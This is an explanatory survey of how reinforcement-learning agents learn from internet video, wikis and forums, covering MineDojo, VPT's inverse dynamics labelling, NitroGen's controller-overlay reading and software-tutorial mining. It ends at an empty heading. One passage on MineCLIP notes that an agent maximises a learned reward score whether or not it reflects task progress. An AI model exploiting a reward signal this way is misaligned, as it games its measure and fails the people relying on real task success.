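# Using internet video, wikis and forum posts as prior knowledge for reinforcement-learning agents

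## What trial and error costs, and what the web can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program attempts a task many times, receives a numerical score for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games and video games and to control robots. The program usually starts with no information about the task. People rarely start this way when they take up a new game or piece of software. They watch a recording of someone else using it, look up a rule or ask on a forum, and the web holds a huge amount of material made for this purpose. Since 2022, several research groups have worked on using that material to give reinforcement-learning programs a head start. Much of the early work used Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build with them in a world made of blocks, because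 many people play it and post recordings.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In Minecraft, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the actions are key presses, clicks and mouse movements. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that is usually zero. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed. In practice, it is a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions (50% for attack, 3% for jump, and so on). Training changes the network so that the agent collects more reward over time.

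The standard way to write the quantity that training tries to maximise, which McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, also use, is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and E is an average over many attempts, since both the policy and the environment involve chance. The factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, which is a problem on long tasks. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that a proficient player needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond tool. With γ at 0.999, a reward 24,000 actions away keeps about 4 parts in 100 billion of its value.

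Policy-gradient methods work roughly as follows. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of attempts, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that came before high rewards and lowers the probability of the others. To learn anything new, the agent must explore by trying actions whose results it has no data on. Early in training, this exploration is little more than the randomness of an untrained network. If no attempt in the batch earns a reward, the total reward after every action is zero, so nothing distinguishes one action from another. The agent can remain stuck this way indefinitely.

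The easiest reward to write is a single point for finishing the task, known as a sparse reward, but agents often fail to learn from it. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained agents on eight short Minecraft tasks using only this reward. In tests, the agents never milked a cow or sheared a sheep, and they failed every time against two of the four monsters. They succeeded in hunting a cow or a sheep in 0.3% of attempts. They beat a zombie 8.8% of the time and a spider 47.8%, presumably because zombies and spiders come after the player, so the agent has less exploring to do.

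The usual remedy is a dense reward, a formula that also rewards progress along the way, such as getting closer to the cow. With hand-written formulas, the same network and learning algorithm milked the cow in 62.8% of attempts and sheared the sheep in 52.3%, although results varied widely between training runs. But the formulas used the game's internal state, including a sensor that reports the true type of each block in view, and a person has to write one for every task. Fan and colleagues' benchmark has more than 3,000 tasks. For about half of them, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", a simple program can't check for success, let alone measure progress.

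### Sixty presses for one log

Baker and colleagues give a smaller example that makes the cost of blind exploration easy to calculate. An agent already stands facing a tree and has to collect one log. It acts twenty times a second, through the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player. A log comes loose after about three seconds of steady hitting, so sixty actions in a row must all be "attack". If the agent lets go of the button, the damage to the block resets. Suppose an untrained policy attacks with probability one half at each step, independently of what it did before. The chance of sixty in a row is

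$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60}\approx 8.7\times 10^{-19}$$

or about 9 in 10^19. An agent that played on without a break, pressing at random, would need on average some 3.7 billion years of game time before its first unbroken run of sixty. Even this flatters the random policy, which in a real game would also turn the camera and wander off.

The chance of success depends heavily on the starting policy. If the agent attacks with probability p, the chance is p^60. At p = 0.9 that is about one success in 560 attempts, or less than half an hour of play, and at p = 0.99 it is better than even. Prior knowledge means anything the agent has before practice that makes useful behaviour more likely. Here, raising the probability of pressing one button in one situation from 50% to 90% improves the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Once successes turn up every half hour, ordinary reinforcement learning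 can learn from them.

The figure also depends on the controls. Earlier Minecraft researchers often had their agents act less frequently, or gave them ready-made macros for attacking and crafting. If one decision covers ten frames, the log takes six correct decisions, and a coin-flipping agent gets it once in 64 tries. MineDojo simplifies the controls too. Its agents craft an item by picking the recipe's number instead of dragging items across a menu, so the zeros in the previous section come from an easier interface than a human player has. Baker and colleagues kept the human controls, and with them the sixty presses, partly because they wanted to learn from recordings of humans, and every shortcut in the interface widens the gap between what the agent does and what the people on video do. They also wanted to avoid engineering a special interface by hand. With these controls, log-gathering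 was nearly impossible to learn by reinforcement learning from scratch in their own experiments.

McCarthy and colleagues call large-scale trial and error on real robots slow, costly and dangerous. They also describe a circular problem in which robots are too limited to collect useful data by themselves, and stay limited because they lack data.

### Copying a demonstrator

The main alternative to trial and error is imitation, and its simplest version is behavioural cloning. The trainer collects pairs of an observation and the action that a demonstrator took at that moment, then fits the policy to predict the action:

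$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, o for observations and a for actions. The penalty at each step is zero if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The agent never has to act during this training, so its learning doesn't depend on succeeding by chance. If demonstrators hold the button down for three seconds whenever they face a tree, a policy that predicts them well will do the same.

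Behavioural cloning has its own drawbacks. It can need a great deal of data because the policy must predict a person's next action from past frames alone, and that action depends on an intention the frames don't show. Its objective also doesn't measure success, so the policy learns to copy whatever the demonstrators typically did, including idling and mistakes.

Learning from demonstrations requires, above all, a record of the actions taken. Online platforms hold large records of moves for chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft, and researchers have trained on them. For most other activities, nobody recorded the actions. MineRL, an earlier Minecraft research project, released 60 million frames of human play with the actions attached, or a little over 800 hours at twenty frames a second. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours more. Fan and colleagues judged it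 infeasible to hire expert players to demonstrate their thousands of tasks, so they used data from the web instead.

### The MineDojo collection

MineDojo combines a Minecraft simulator, the benchmark of tasks already described and a knowledge base of web material about the game. The knowledge base matters here because it shows, at scale, what the web can offer an agent.

| Source | What the team gathered | Main filters | Used to train the 2022 agent |
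|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | More than 730,000 narrated videos, 33 years of footage, 2.2 billion words of English transcript | English transcript; at least 100 views; at least a minute long; no age restriction | Yes, in part |
| Minecraft Wiki | 6,735 pages with text, tables, images and recipes | None by score or popularity | No |
| Reddit, r/Minecraft | More than 340,000 posts and 6.6 million comments | Score of at least 5; no adult content | No |

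The team searched for channels through YouTube's official data interface, because a direct search for videos returns only a limited number. They listed every video each channel had uploaded and kept only those the uploader had filed under Minecraft. An automatic toxicity detector then removed videos with offensive titles or descriptions, and also screened the Reddit posts. HowTo100M, a well-known set of instructional videos about everyday tasks, contains 15 years of footage, less than half as much as the Minecraft collection.

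For each wiki page, the team saved the text, the images, a full-page screenshot and the position of every visual element (2.2 million elements across all pages). They recorded the layout because part of the meaning depends on it when a page mixes tables with small item icons. For Reddit, they stored which comment replies to which, so that a reader can rebuild each thread.

Fan and colleagues trained only on the video. They say they did not use the wiki data in their experiments or the Reddit data for training, but they offer both to other researchers. They suggest giving the recipes to a planning program and training a language model on the forum threads to write instructions. They also used little of the video. Their reward model, MineCLIP, learned from 640,000 clips of at most sixteen seconds each, which comes to no more than 2,900 hours, or about 1% of the 33 years. MineDojo's results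 are therefore evidence about a small part of the narrated video, and they don't show whether wikis and forums help an agent.

The videos had one other use, as a source of goals for an agent meant to handle open-ended play. Annotators skimmed the titles of tutorial videos, spending a few seconds on each, then watched the promising ones and wrote down what the player was trying to do. This produced 1,042 tasks, including "make an automated mining machine".

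The MineDojo team advertises all three databases on its website as open to download, but the YouTube database contains only video identifiers and metadata such as titles and view counts. The paper cites "legal concerns" for leaving out the video files and transcripts. Anyone who wants the footage has to download it from YouTube, and some of it will have disappeared since 2022.

### What each source leaves out

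A recording of a player cutting down a tree shows timing and movement, including how close the player stands, that the arm keeps swinging, when the block breaks and where the player goes next. Thousands of recordings together also show the usual order of work, with wood before tables and tables before tools. But video lacks almost everything the formulas above require. It doesn't record which key was down, and it contains no rewards, no statement of the player's goal and no mark where one attempt ends and another begins. For robots, McCarthy and colleagues add touch, force and joint positions to the list of missing information, since a camera records none of them directly.

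Unlabelled video doesn't show which changes the player caused and which would have happened anyway. When a cow slides off the left edge of the screen, the player may have turned right or the cow may have walked.

Learning from internet video is easier in Minecraft than in robotics, because the player on YouTube and the agent in the simulator have the same body and see similar images. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has to learn from people using their hands, often filmed from across the room. Narration helps identify what a clip is about, but only loosely, because a player may well mention a cow when none is on screen.

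Wiki pages supply rules that are hard to learn from video. The Minecraft Wiki covers nearly every rule of the game in exact detail, down to which ingredients go where in a recipe, which a viewer of a video would have to work out from tiny icons moving across a menu. But wiki pages don't contain motor skills. An instruction to hit a tree until a log drops doesn't teach an agent to keep the crosshair on the trunk for sixty frames. The words also need grounding, which means linking them to objects and actions in the agent's environment, so that "oak log" refers to a particular brown texture on the screen. Editors wrote the pages for people, and Fan and colleagues found no common format across them, so converting even a recipe into a form that a program can use takes some effort.

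An exact rule can matter a good deal, as a by-product of MineDojo illustrates. The team asked GPT-3, a large language model of the time, to write step-by-step guidance for some of the tasks. Its nine steps for making a gold pickaxe include mining iron and gathering the iron ingots. In the game, mining iron yields ore, and only a furnace turns ore into ingots. An agent that followed the list to the letter would stall at that point, for want of one fact that anybody can find on the wiki. (The team did not feed this guidance to its agent either.)

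Players post on forums when something goes wrong or they can't work out how to do something, and the replies contain workarounds that no reference page would include. These replies vary a lot in reliability. MineDojo's threshold of five upvotes measures whether people liked a post, which is weak evidence that its advice works, especially on a board where many posts exist to show off a building. Threads offer some protection, since corrections often appear directly below mistakes. Answers can also go out of date, because the game changes with each update and nobody goes back to fix them.

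### Four forms the knowledge can take

An agent cannot use any of this material as it stands. McCarthy and colleagues classify what a system can learn from video by its role in reinforcement learning, and three of their categories cover most of the work: a policy, a reward model and a model that predicts what happens next. They also list the value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation onward. An agent can also look up passages of text while it acts, a use that a survey of video has less reason to discuss at length.

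A pretrained policy addresses the log problem directly by raising p. The agent starts out doing roughly what people do in front of trees and can improve with practice. Baker and colleagues took this route with VPT, after training a separate model to infer the missing key presses from gameplay video. Because the policy learns from demonstrators, it will be unreliable in situations that few of them recorded.

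A reward model changes the rewards an agent receives for its first attempts, which remain as random as before. MineCLIP, for example, is a network that scores how well the last few seconds of play match a sentence such as "milk a cow". If the model gives a slightly higher score to an agent that faces a tree and swings at it, the learning algorithm can reinforce that behaviour long before the first log drops. However, the agent will maximise the score whether or not it reflects progress on the task, and a model trained on YouTube footage has never been tested against an agent searching for ways to raise its score.

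A world model predicts what an agent will observe next, given its current situation and an action. The agent can then try out actions inside the model, which is useful when real attempts are slow or break equipment. Ordinary video can help train the model because it shows what tends to follow what. But unlabelled video doesn't show how the future depends on the agent's own actions, so training usually also requires some recordings with known actions. Prediction errors also accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, so a plan that works in the model may fail in reality.

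In principle, an agent can use text it looks up without new training. The agent, or a language model that plans for it, finds the relevant page and reads it. If the page is wrong, somebody can correct it without changing the agent, whereas a single fact stored in a network's parameters is hard to find or fix. But looked-up text still has the weaknesses of the wiki page it comes from. For example, it can supply the furnace step in the gold pickaxe recipe but not the sixty presses.

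The forms can be combined, at least in principle. Fan and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a policy like VPT's, meaning training it further on a narrower task, with MineCLIP's scores as the reward. An agent could similarly use web text to choose which tool to make next and a video-trained policy to press the keys. Combining the forms makes it harder to tell which one led to a success, though. An agent that succeeds with a wiki page open may have relied entirely on its language model's general training.

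### Whether the collecting is allowed

Platforms have clear rules against scraping without permission, but the law is unsettled. YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) bar users from downloading videos unless the service or YouTube permits it, and from using scrapers without written permission, with an exception for public search engines. The American lawsuits of 2026 are largely about a separate rule, a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. In one of them, a federal judge in California let video creators proceed against TikTok's owner over the alleged scraping of millions of YouTube videos to train video generators, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Reddit, which licenses its content for use in Google's and OpenAI's AI tools, can also proceed with most of its case against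 the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search firm Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) contrasts that ruling with another court's dismissal of Google's suit against SerpApi, where the complaint lacked detail about Google's licences. All three are early rulings on whether a complaint is sufficient to proceed, and none settles whether training on scraped video or forum posts is lawful.

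## Recovering a player's button presses from gameplay video

Behavioural cloning needs the player's button presses, which gameplay video usually leaves out. Researchers have two main ways to recover them. One is to infer them from how the picture changes between frames, as OpenAI did for Minecraft in 2022 with VPT. The other is to have a program read them from a small on-screen controller that lights up each button the player presses. This works only when the player was running software that draws the controller. NVIDIA's NitroGen project used this method in 2026 to collect actions from more than 1,000 games. In both cases, the recovered actions are used to train a policy as if they had been recorded during play.

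### Cleaning the footage

Baker and colleagues searched the web with about thirty phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", a few in other languages. They threw out videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned consoles, multiplayer, time-lapse and similar terms, which left about 270,000 hours.

The team wanted footage of survival mode, in which the player starts with nothing, and no graphics on top of the game. Many of the videos showed something else, or had a webcam picture, a channel logo or a subscribe button over part of the screen. The team paid workers to sort 8,800 still frames into clean survival play, survival play with something drawn over it, and everything else, at a cost of about $320. The team then ran each frame through CLIP, an existing image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They trained a simple classifier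 to recognise clean frames from those numbers and used it to check three frames of every second of video. They kept videos in which at least 80% of frames passed and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds or longer, which left about 70,000 hours.

Baker and colleagues filtered the footage mainly for simplicity and to save computing time. They expected a big enough model to handle the discarded footage too.

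### Looking at the frames on both sides

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it. To train one, the team needed some footage with known actions, so it hired players at $20 an hour and gave them a version of the game that logged their key presses and mouse movements. The model trained on 1,962 hours of this, made up of ordinary play and sessions of chopping wood, with the objective

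$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\phi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

Here φ stands for the model's parameters and T for the length of a clip, which was 128 frames (6.4 seconds). The inverse model differs from behavioural cloning only in that it uses the whole clip, including frames after moment t, while cloning uses only the frames up to t. For each frame, it outputs the probability that each key is down and sorts the mouse movement along each axis into one of 11 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. On contractor recordings kept out of training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly, and its mouse predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the real movements (R² = 0.97).

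The later frames make the problem much easier. Suppose a player stands with a tree to the left and a cow to the right. A policy has to predict which way the player will turn, but the inverse model also receives the next frame. If the whole scene has shifted to the right in that frame, the player turned left.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. In the simplest case, with two frames that show everything relevant, the probability of an action is

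$$p(a\mid o_t,o_{t+1})=\frac{\pi(a\mid o_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid o_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a')}$$

The factor π is how often players take action a in that situation. The other factor is how likely the next frame is if they do, which depends on the game's mechanics. Say players walk forward 80% of the time and backward 20%. If the next frame is 100 times more likely after a backward step, the formula gives backward a probability of 96%, so the players' habit has little effect. If the next frame looks the same either way, the formula returns the original 80% and 20%. The mechanics are far simpler than the range of things people might want to do, so a model can learn them from less data.

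Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, tested this explanation in small mazes, where an expert always took the right route. Subtracting the agent's old position from its new one reveals the move, so a simple linear classifier labelled every move correctly after enough examples. A linear classifier could not clone the expert from the current position alone, because that requires memorising the way out. A larger network could, but it needed more examples, especially in bigger mazes. In another test, on an open grid, the expert picked at random between equally good moves. With few examples, cloning got worse as the expert became more random, while a policy trained on inferred labels was affected much less, since the change in position still reveals the move.

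Mazes are an easy case, because nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Morin and colleagues also compared the methods on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Inferring labels beat plain cloning by a wide margin in nine of them and helped little or not at all in the rest. On average, the advantage was larger in games where the agent moves only when it acts than in games where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it. Minecraft has gravity and other moving creatures, but Baker and colleagues found that their inverse model needed about a hundredth of the data that a cloned policy did.

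### Cloning from inferred labels

The team ran the inverse model over the 70,000 hours in overlapping clips and kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames of each clip. Except at the two ends of a video, every label therefore had at least 1.6 seconds of footage on each side to draw on. The policy then trained by behavioural cloning on these pseudo-labels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad a_t\sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

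This is the ordinary cloning objective, except that each label is sampled from the inverse model's probabilities (the symbol ~ means "sampled from").

Human players press nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in 95% of them. Baker and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that an agent that pauses sees a still picture, and in the training data a still picture is usually followed by more stillness. To counter this, they deleted every frame without an action from the training data. A later comparison suggested that deleting only pauses of three frames or more would have been slightly better, but they had already trained their largest models.

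Key combinations caused another problem. If half the players in some situation move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item, a policy that decides each key separately can only learn that each of the four keys has a 50% chance of being pressed. It will then produce one of the two real combinations only once in eight tries, and will sometimes press nothing. The final policy instead chose among 8,461 key combinations, with a separate choice of where to move the mouse.

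### What the cloned policy could do

Training the full policy, a network with half a billion parameters, took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. Baker and colleagues then ran it in new Minecraft worlds for an hour at a time, with no reward and no instructions. It cut down trees, which an agent learning from scratch with the same controls almost never managed. It turned logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, which is needed to make most later tools. It also swam, hunted animals, ate what it found and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself.

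The policy did all this much less often than people do. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44, and never went on to make a tool. This is partly to be expected from a policy that copies everyone, since most recordings don't show the first few minutes of a new world and the agent gets no signal that it should make tools.

Fine-tuning the policy on either of two narrower datasets improved it a lot. For the first, the team picked out about 3,000 hours of web video whose titles and descriptions suggested that players were starting a new world, and took only the first five minutes of each video. After further cloning on these, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but it showed no new skills. The other dataset was 420 hours of ten-minute sessions in which contractors built a basic house. The policy fine-tuned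 on it collected 7 times as many logs as before fine-tuning, made 213 times as many crafting tables, and also made wooden and stone tools.

A 213-fold increase on the baseline of 0.19 crafting tables an hour would be about 40 an hour, several times what the contractors made and far more than a player needs. These counts measure how readily the agent performs a step, and only loosely how well it plays. The house-building data also differ from the web video in having recorded actions, coming from the same game engine as the test, and concentrating on one task, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. Reinforcement learning starting from the early-game version later got the agent as far as making diamond pickaxes.

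### How many hours it takes

To see how good the labels had to be, Baker and colleagues trained inverse models on different amounts of contractor data. They used each model to label the early-game videos, then cloned a new policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing if the inverse model was trained on less than 10 hours of recorded play, and made no crafting tables below 50 hours. Improvements stopped at about 100 hours, which would have cost $2,000 in wages, while the team had spent about $40,000 on its 1,962 hours. The test covers only simple items that players make in the first few minutes, so it is weak evidence about labels for rarer actions.

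Policies kept improving with more unlabelled video. Those cloned directly from up to 1,000 hours of contractor play never made a crafting table before fine-tuning, and neither did a policy trained on 5,000 hours of web video. After fine-tuning on house-building, only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That policy was also about seven times larger than the others in the comparison, so size may explain part of the difference. In a separate test, though, the smallest network made the most items before fine-tuning, and the largest made the most only afterward. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks relied too much on how web video looks, and that a little footage from the real game engine corrected this. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

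### Reading the buttons off the screen

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) recovered button presses from on-screen controller displays rather than inferring them from game physics. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, often show these displays so that viewers can follow their inputs, and other players now do this too. The team collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators.

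The on-screen drawing of the controller varies between creators in type, size, position and transparency, so the program first has to find it. It compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 images of common controllers by matching distinctive points. A match counts only if at least 20 points fit the same shift, scaling and rotation. The program then crops out the best-matching region.

A second network takes the cropped controller drawing two frames at a time and predicts which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. To train it, the team used the same overlay software to draw controllers with random buttons pressed onto game footage, which gave eight million frames whose labels were already known. They varied the opacity, size and video compression to imitate real uploads.

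To test the reader, Magne and colleagues recorded six games along with the true controller input. The reader got 96% of button states right on average, from 91% for PlayStation 4 controllers to 98% for Xbox One. For joystick positions, R² averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. These figures aren't comparable with VPT's, because the games and controls are different and the controller itself is visible in the reader's input.

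A policy trained on the raw 71,000 hours was idle too often, as VPT's had been, so the team kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This left 55% of the footage, or about 40,000 hours. The team also blanked out the controller drawing in the corner of every frame. Otherwise the policy could have learned to read the button presses from the drawing, which won't be there when it plays.

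The resulting policy takes one frame and outputs the next 16 actions. Without further training, it succeeded in 38% to 62% of attempts, depending on the type of game and task. Some of the games generate new levels each time, so memorising YouTube videos can't explain all of its successes. There was no clear difference in success rate between these games and ones with fixed levels.

A harder test is whether pretraining helps in a game that is new to the policy. The team left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same play. They did this for a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) and a 3D action role-playing game.

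| Game left out, and training data | Tasks completed after NitroGen pretraining | From scratch | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike, 60 hours | 53.0% | 48.1% | 10% |
| Roguelike, 120 hours | 65.6% | 57.8% | 13% |
| Roguelike, 240 hours | 81.0% | 76.0% | 7% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours: combat | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours: navigation | 60.0% | 48.0% | 25% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours: tasks specific to the game | 66.6% | 63.3% | 5% |

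The average gain from pretraining on the roguelike was about 10%, and a network trained from scratch on 120 hours of play did better than the pretrained one with 60. The 52% gain was for combat, which is common in the action games that dominate the dataset, and pretraining barely helped with tasks peculiar to the new game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), treats strength in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and NitroGen's evidence for transfer is modest so far. The policy also can't follow instructions or plan ahead, and the dataset contains little footage of keyboard games such as strategy titles, whose players rarely use a controller.

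Some games save exact records of play. Reka, an AI company, reads each player's button inputs for every frame from the replay files of the shooter Counter-Strike 2 and renders the matching video from the same files, so it doesn't have to infer the inputs from the video.

### One labeller for many games

VPT's inverse model works only for Minecraft. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green et al., 2025) trained an inverse model and a policy for a range of games, mainly simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS titles. It replaced VPT's hand-labelled filter with a commercial vision-language model. This model selected relevant videos by their titles, descriptions and thumbnails, then removed introductions and other scenes without gameplay.

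The main experiment by Yue and colleagues measured how well a policy predicts human actions in recordings kept out of training. The score is perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and higher for worse. A policy trained on a tenth of their recorded play reached 1.40 at best and then began to overfit. Adding video with inferred labels to the same tenth lowered perplexity to 1.08. A policy trained on all of the recorded play, with the same total number of frames, did better still, so the inferred labels were useful but less so than real ones. Yue and colleagues judged actual play mostly by watching it, and describe it as novice-level.

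They also ran into a problem that good labels don't prevent. People hold keys down for many frames, so the previous action is an excellent predictor of the next one, and the policy learned to copy it and made little use of the screen. It predicted actions well but played badly until the team removed past actions from its input. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026), the same team restored the past actions and found that the copying problem shrank as they increased the size of the network and the amount of data. They released more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, with the keyboard and mouse inputs recorded, and reported that their best model plays a variety of 3D games competitively with people.

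*D2E* (2025) also uses an inverse model that covers many games, and applies it to YouTube footage without filtering out inventory menus or map screens. The accuracy of such models varies a lot on games missing from their training data. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) reports keyboard accuracy on new games of 63% for Battlefield 6 and 28% for Ogu and the Secret Forest.

Pillai and colleagues also argue that a single accuracy figure hides failures on rare keys. In the racing game Trackmania, players press "forward" about four times as often as "left" or "right", so a model that always predicts "forward" gets high accuracy. They trained small inverse models on about 25 minutes of play and scored each key separately with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false presses. Their best model was 93.8% accurate overall, with an F1 of 0.92 for forward,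 0.69 for braking and 0.62 for the key that resets the car.

The Trackmania model's mistakes tended to come where the frames don't clearly show which key was pressed. It missed braking in mid-air, which has no immediate visible effect, and it mistook a car reversing to the right for one driving forward to the left, because the camera was moving too. In the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077, a model trained the same way sometimes labelled walking backward as walking forward. For the steering keys, the Trackmania model's F1 was 0.87, compared with roughly 0.8 for a policy that predicts the next key press without seeing later frames. Pillai and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned the players' average habits. By Bayes' rule, a model should rely more on those habits when the frames are ambiguous. More data would probably help, since 25 minutes is very little compared with VPT's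 1,962 hours, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity in cases like mid-air braking.

### Which label errors average out

A cloned policy doesn't memorise individual labels if it has enough data. In each situation it learns the average of the labels it saw there:

$$\pi(a\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{IDM}}(a\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)\;\big|\;o_1,\dots,o_t\,\big]$$

The average covers everything that might have happened next. If the inverse model's probabilities are right, it equals how often players took the action, even if many individual labels are wrong. Morin and colleagues prove this for pairs of frames. They also show that, with unlimited unlabelled video, a policy's average error can't be larger than the inverse model's, when both errors are measured as the distance between the learned and the true probabilities.

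More accurate labels can produce a worse policy. Suppose players who have run into a wall hold "left" 30% of the time, with no visible effect. A good inverse model gives "left" a probability of 0.3 in each of these frames. Labels drawn at random with that probability are wrong 42% of the time, but 30% of them are "left", so the policy learns the right frequency. Always choosing the more likely label would be wrong only 30% of the time, but no frame would be labelled "left", so the policy would never learn to press it there.

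Systematic labeling errors don't average out. If an inverse model keeps mistaking reversing for driving forward, the policy learns to drive forward when it should back away from a wall, and more video only reinforces the mistake. Missed presses also cause problems when a button must be held. If the labels miss one "attack" frame in ten while players chop a tree, the policy will attack with a probability of about 0.9 on each frame, and will get a log only about once in 560 attempts. VPT's policy did collect logs, so its labels for chopping were presumably much more accurate than its 90.6% average, which is plausible because the player's arm visibly swings.

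Magne and colleagues note that overlay software shows button presses with a small delay. If the recorded presses are always late, the policy learns to react late. Players also change their controller's sensitivity and button layout, so the same input can mean different things in different videos. A policy that averages over those videos blends the settings and may suit none of them. VPT's inverse model predicts each key separately, so when two combinations are both plausible, random draws can produce a combination that no player pressed.

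Averaging also needs many examples of the same situation. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that inverse models make most of their errors at the edges of their training data, where there is little footage of any kind. In Minecraft these would be situations the contractors seldom reached. The 100-hour result comes from the first few minutes of play, which every player goes through, so it doesn't cover those situations.

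## Recovering clicks and keystrokes from software tutorials

Software tutorials, like gameplay video, don't record the user's clicks and keystrokes. Two projects have recovered these actions at scale, both with inverse dynamics models like the one VPT used for Minecraft. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps, each with a screenshot and an action. The start-up Standard Intelligence described the other project, FDM-1, in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (February 2026). FDM-1 learns from continuous video and chooses an action 30 times a second.

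### What the screen shows and what it hides

Screen recordings suit this method better than most video. Letters appear as the user types them, and the cursor's path is usually visible. Most of the screen also stays still until the user does something, whereas animals in Minecraft move on their own. If a menu opens under the cursor, the user almost certainly clicked.

The method breaks down when an action has no visible effect. For example, if a user selects a sentence and presses Ctrl+C, the next frame looks the same as if the user had pressed nothing. With only the surrounding frames, the labeller has to guess based on how often users copy text in general. Evidence of the copy comes later, when the same sentence appears somewhere else all at once, and even that shows only that the user copied it sometime after selecting it. Standard Intelligence therefore gives its labeller minutes of video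 to work from.

Other actions have a visible effect that a different action could also have caused. A dialog box may close because the user pressed Enter, pressed Escape or clicked a button, and the cursor's position is only partial evidence of which one happened.

### Finding footage with a cursor in it

Lu and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, began by searching for terms such as "Excel tutorial". If at least 80% of the videos they sampled from a channel were suitable, they took all of its uploads, since channels tend to stick to one subject. This gave them about 55,000 videos, or 10,000 hours. Their criteria included a maximum age of five years for recordings, because software menus and buttons change.

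Tutorials also contain slides and shots of the presenter talking. To remove these, the team trained a small detector, ScreenFilter, to find the mouse cursor. They made its training images by pasting cursors onto 15,000 screenshots, so they knew where the cursor was in each one. The detector checks one or two frames per second, and the filter keeps stretches of at least six seconds in which 80% of the frames contain a cursor. About 7,400 hours of video passed the filter. Footage of slides with a cursor moving over them would presumably pass too.

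### When the user acted, and what the action was

VPT's inverse model labels every frame, which suits a game where players act almost constantly. But someone recording a tutorial may click once and then talk for twenty seconds, so Lu and colleagues used one model to find when an action happened and another to work out its details. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) with 7 billion parameters. The training data came from OpenCUA, a project that logged people's mouse and keyboard input as they carried out tasks on a computer.

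The detector takes ten seconds of video at four frames per second and outputs a list of actions with start and end times, such as a click from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds and typing from 3.5 to 5.5. The team trained it on 154 hours of logged recordings and tested it on another 23 hours, counting a detection as correct if the type was right and the times overlapped at all. By that lenient measure, 88% of its detections were correct, and it found 70% of the 20,282 real actions. It found 80% of scrolls, 76% of clicks, 64% of typing and 52% of drags, but only 8% of individual key presses. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how little key presses change on screen. The short clips probably make copying even harder to detect, because the paste that would reveal it will often fall outside the ten seconds.

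The other model takes up to 20 frames from each detected action and predicts its details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. YouTube videos have no log of the user's actions to check against, so reviewers judged 500 predictions by whether the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. They accepted 65.8% overall, with rates of 71% for clicks, 67% for typing, 37% for drags and 36% for key presses. The sample has a similar mix of action types to the full dataset. If it is otherwise representative, about a third of the 1.52 million steps are wrong, or around 13 in a typical video of 39 steps.

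Finally, GPT-5 wrote a short first-person explanation for each step, such as why the user is opening a menu now. It was given the action, screenshots from before and after the action, and the narration from a minute on either side. Each finished step consists of a screenshot, the explanation, and the action with its details.

### What the mined steps added

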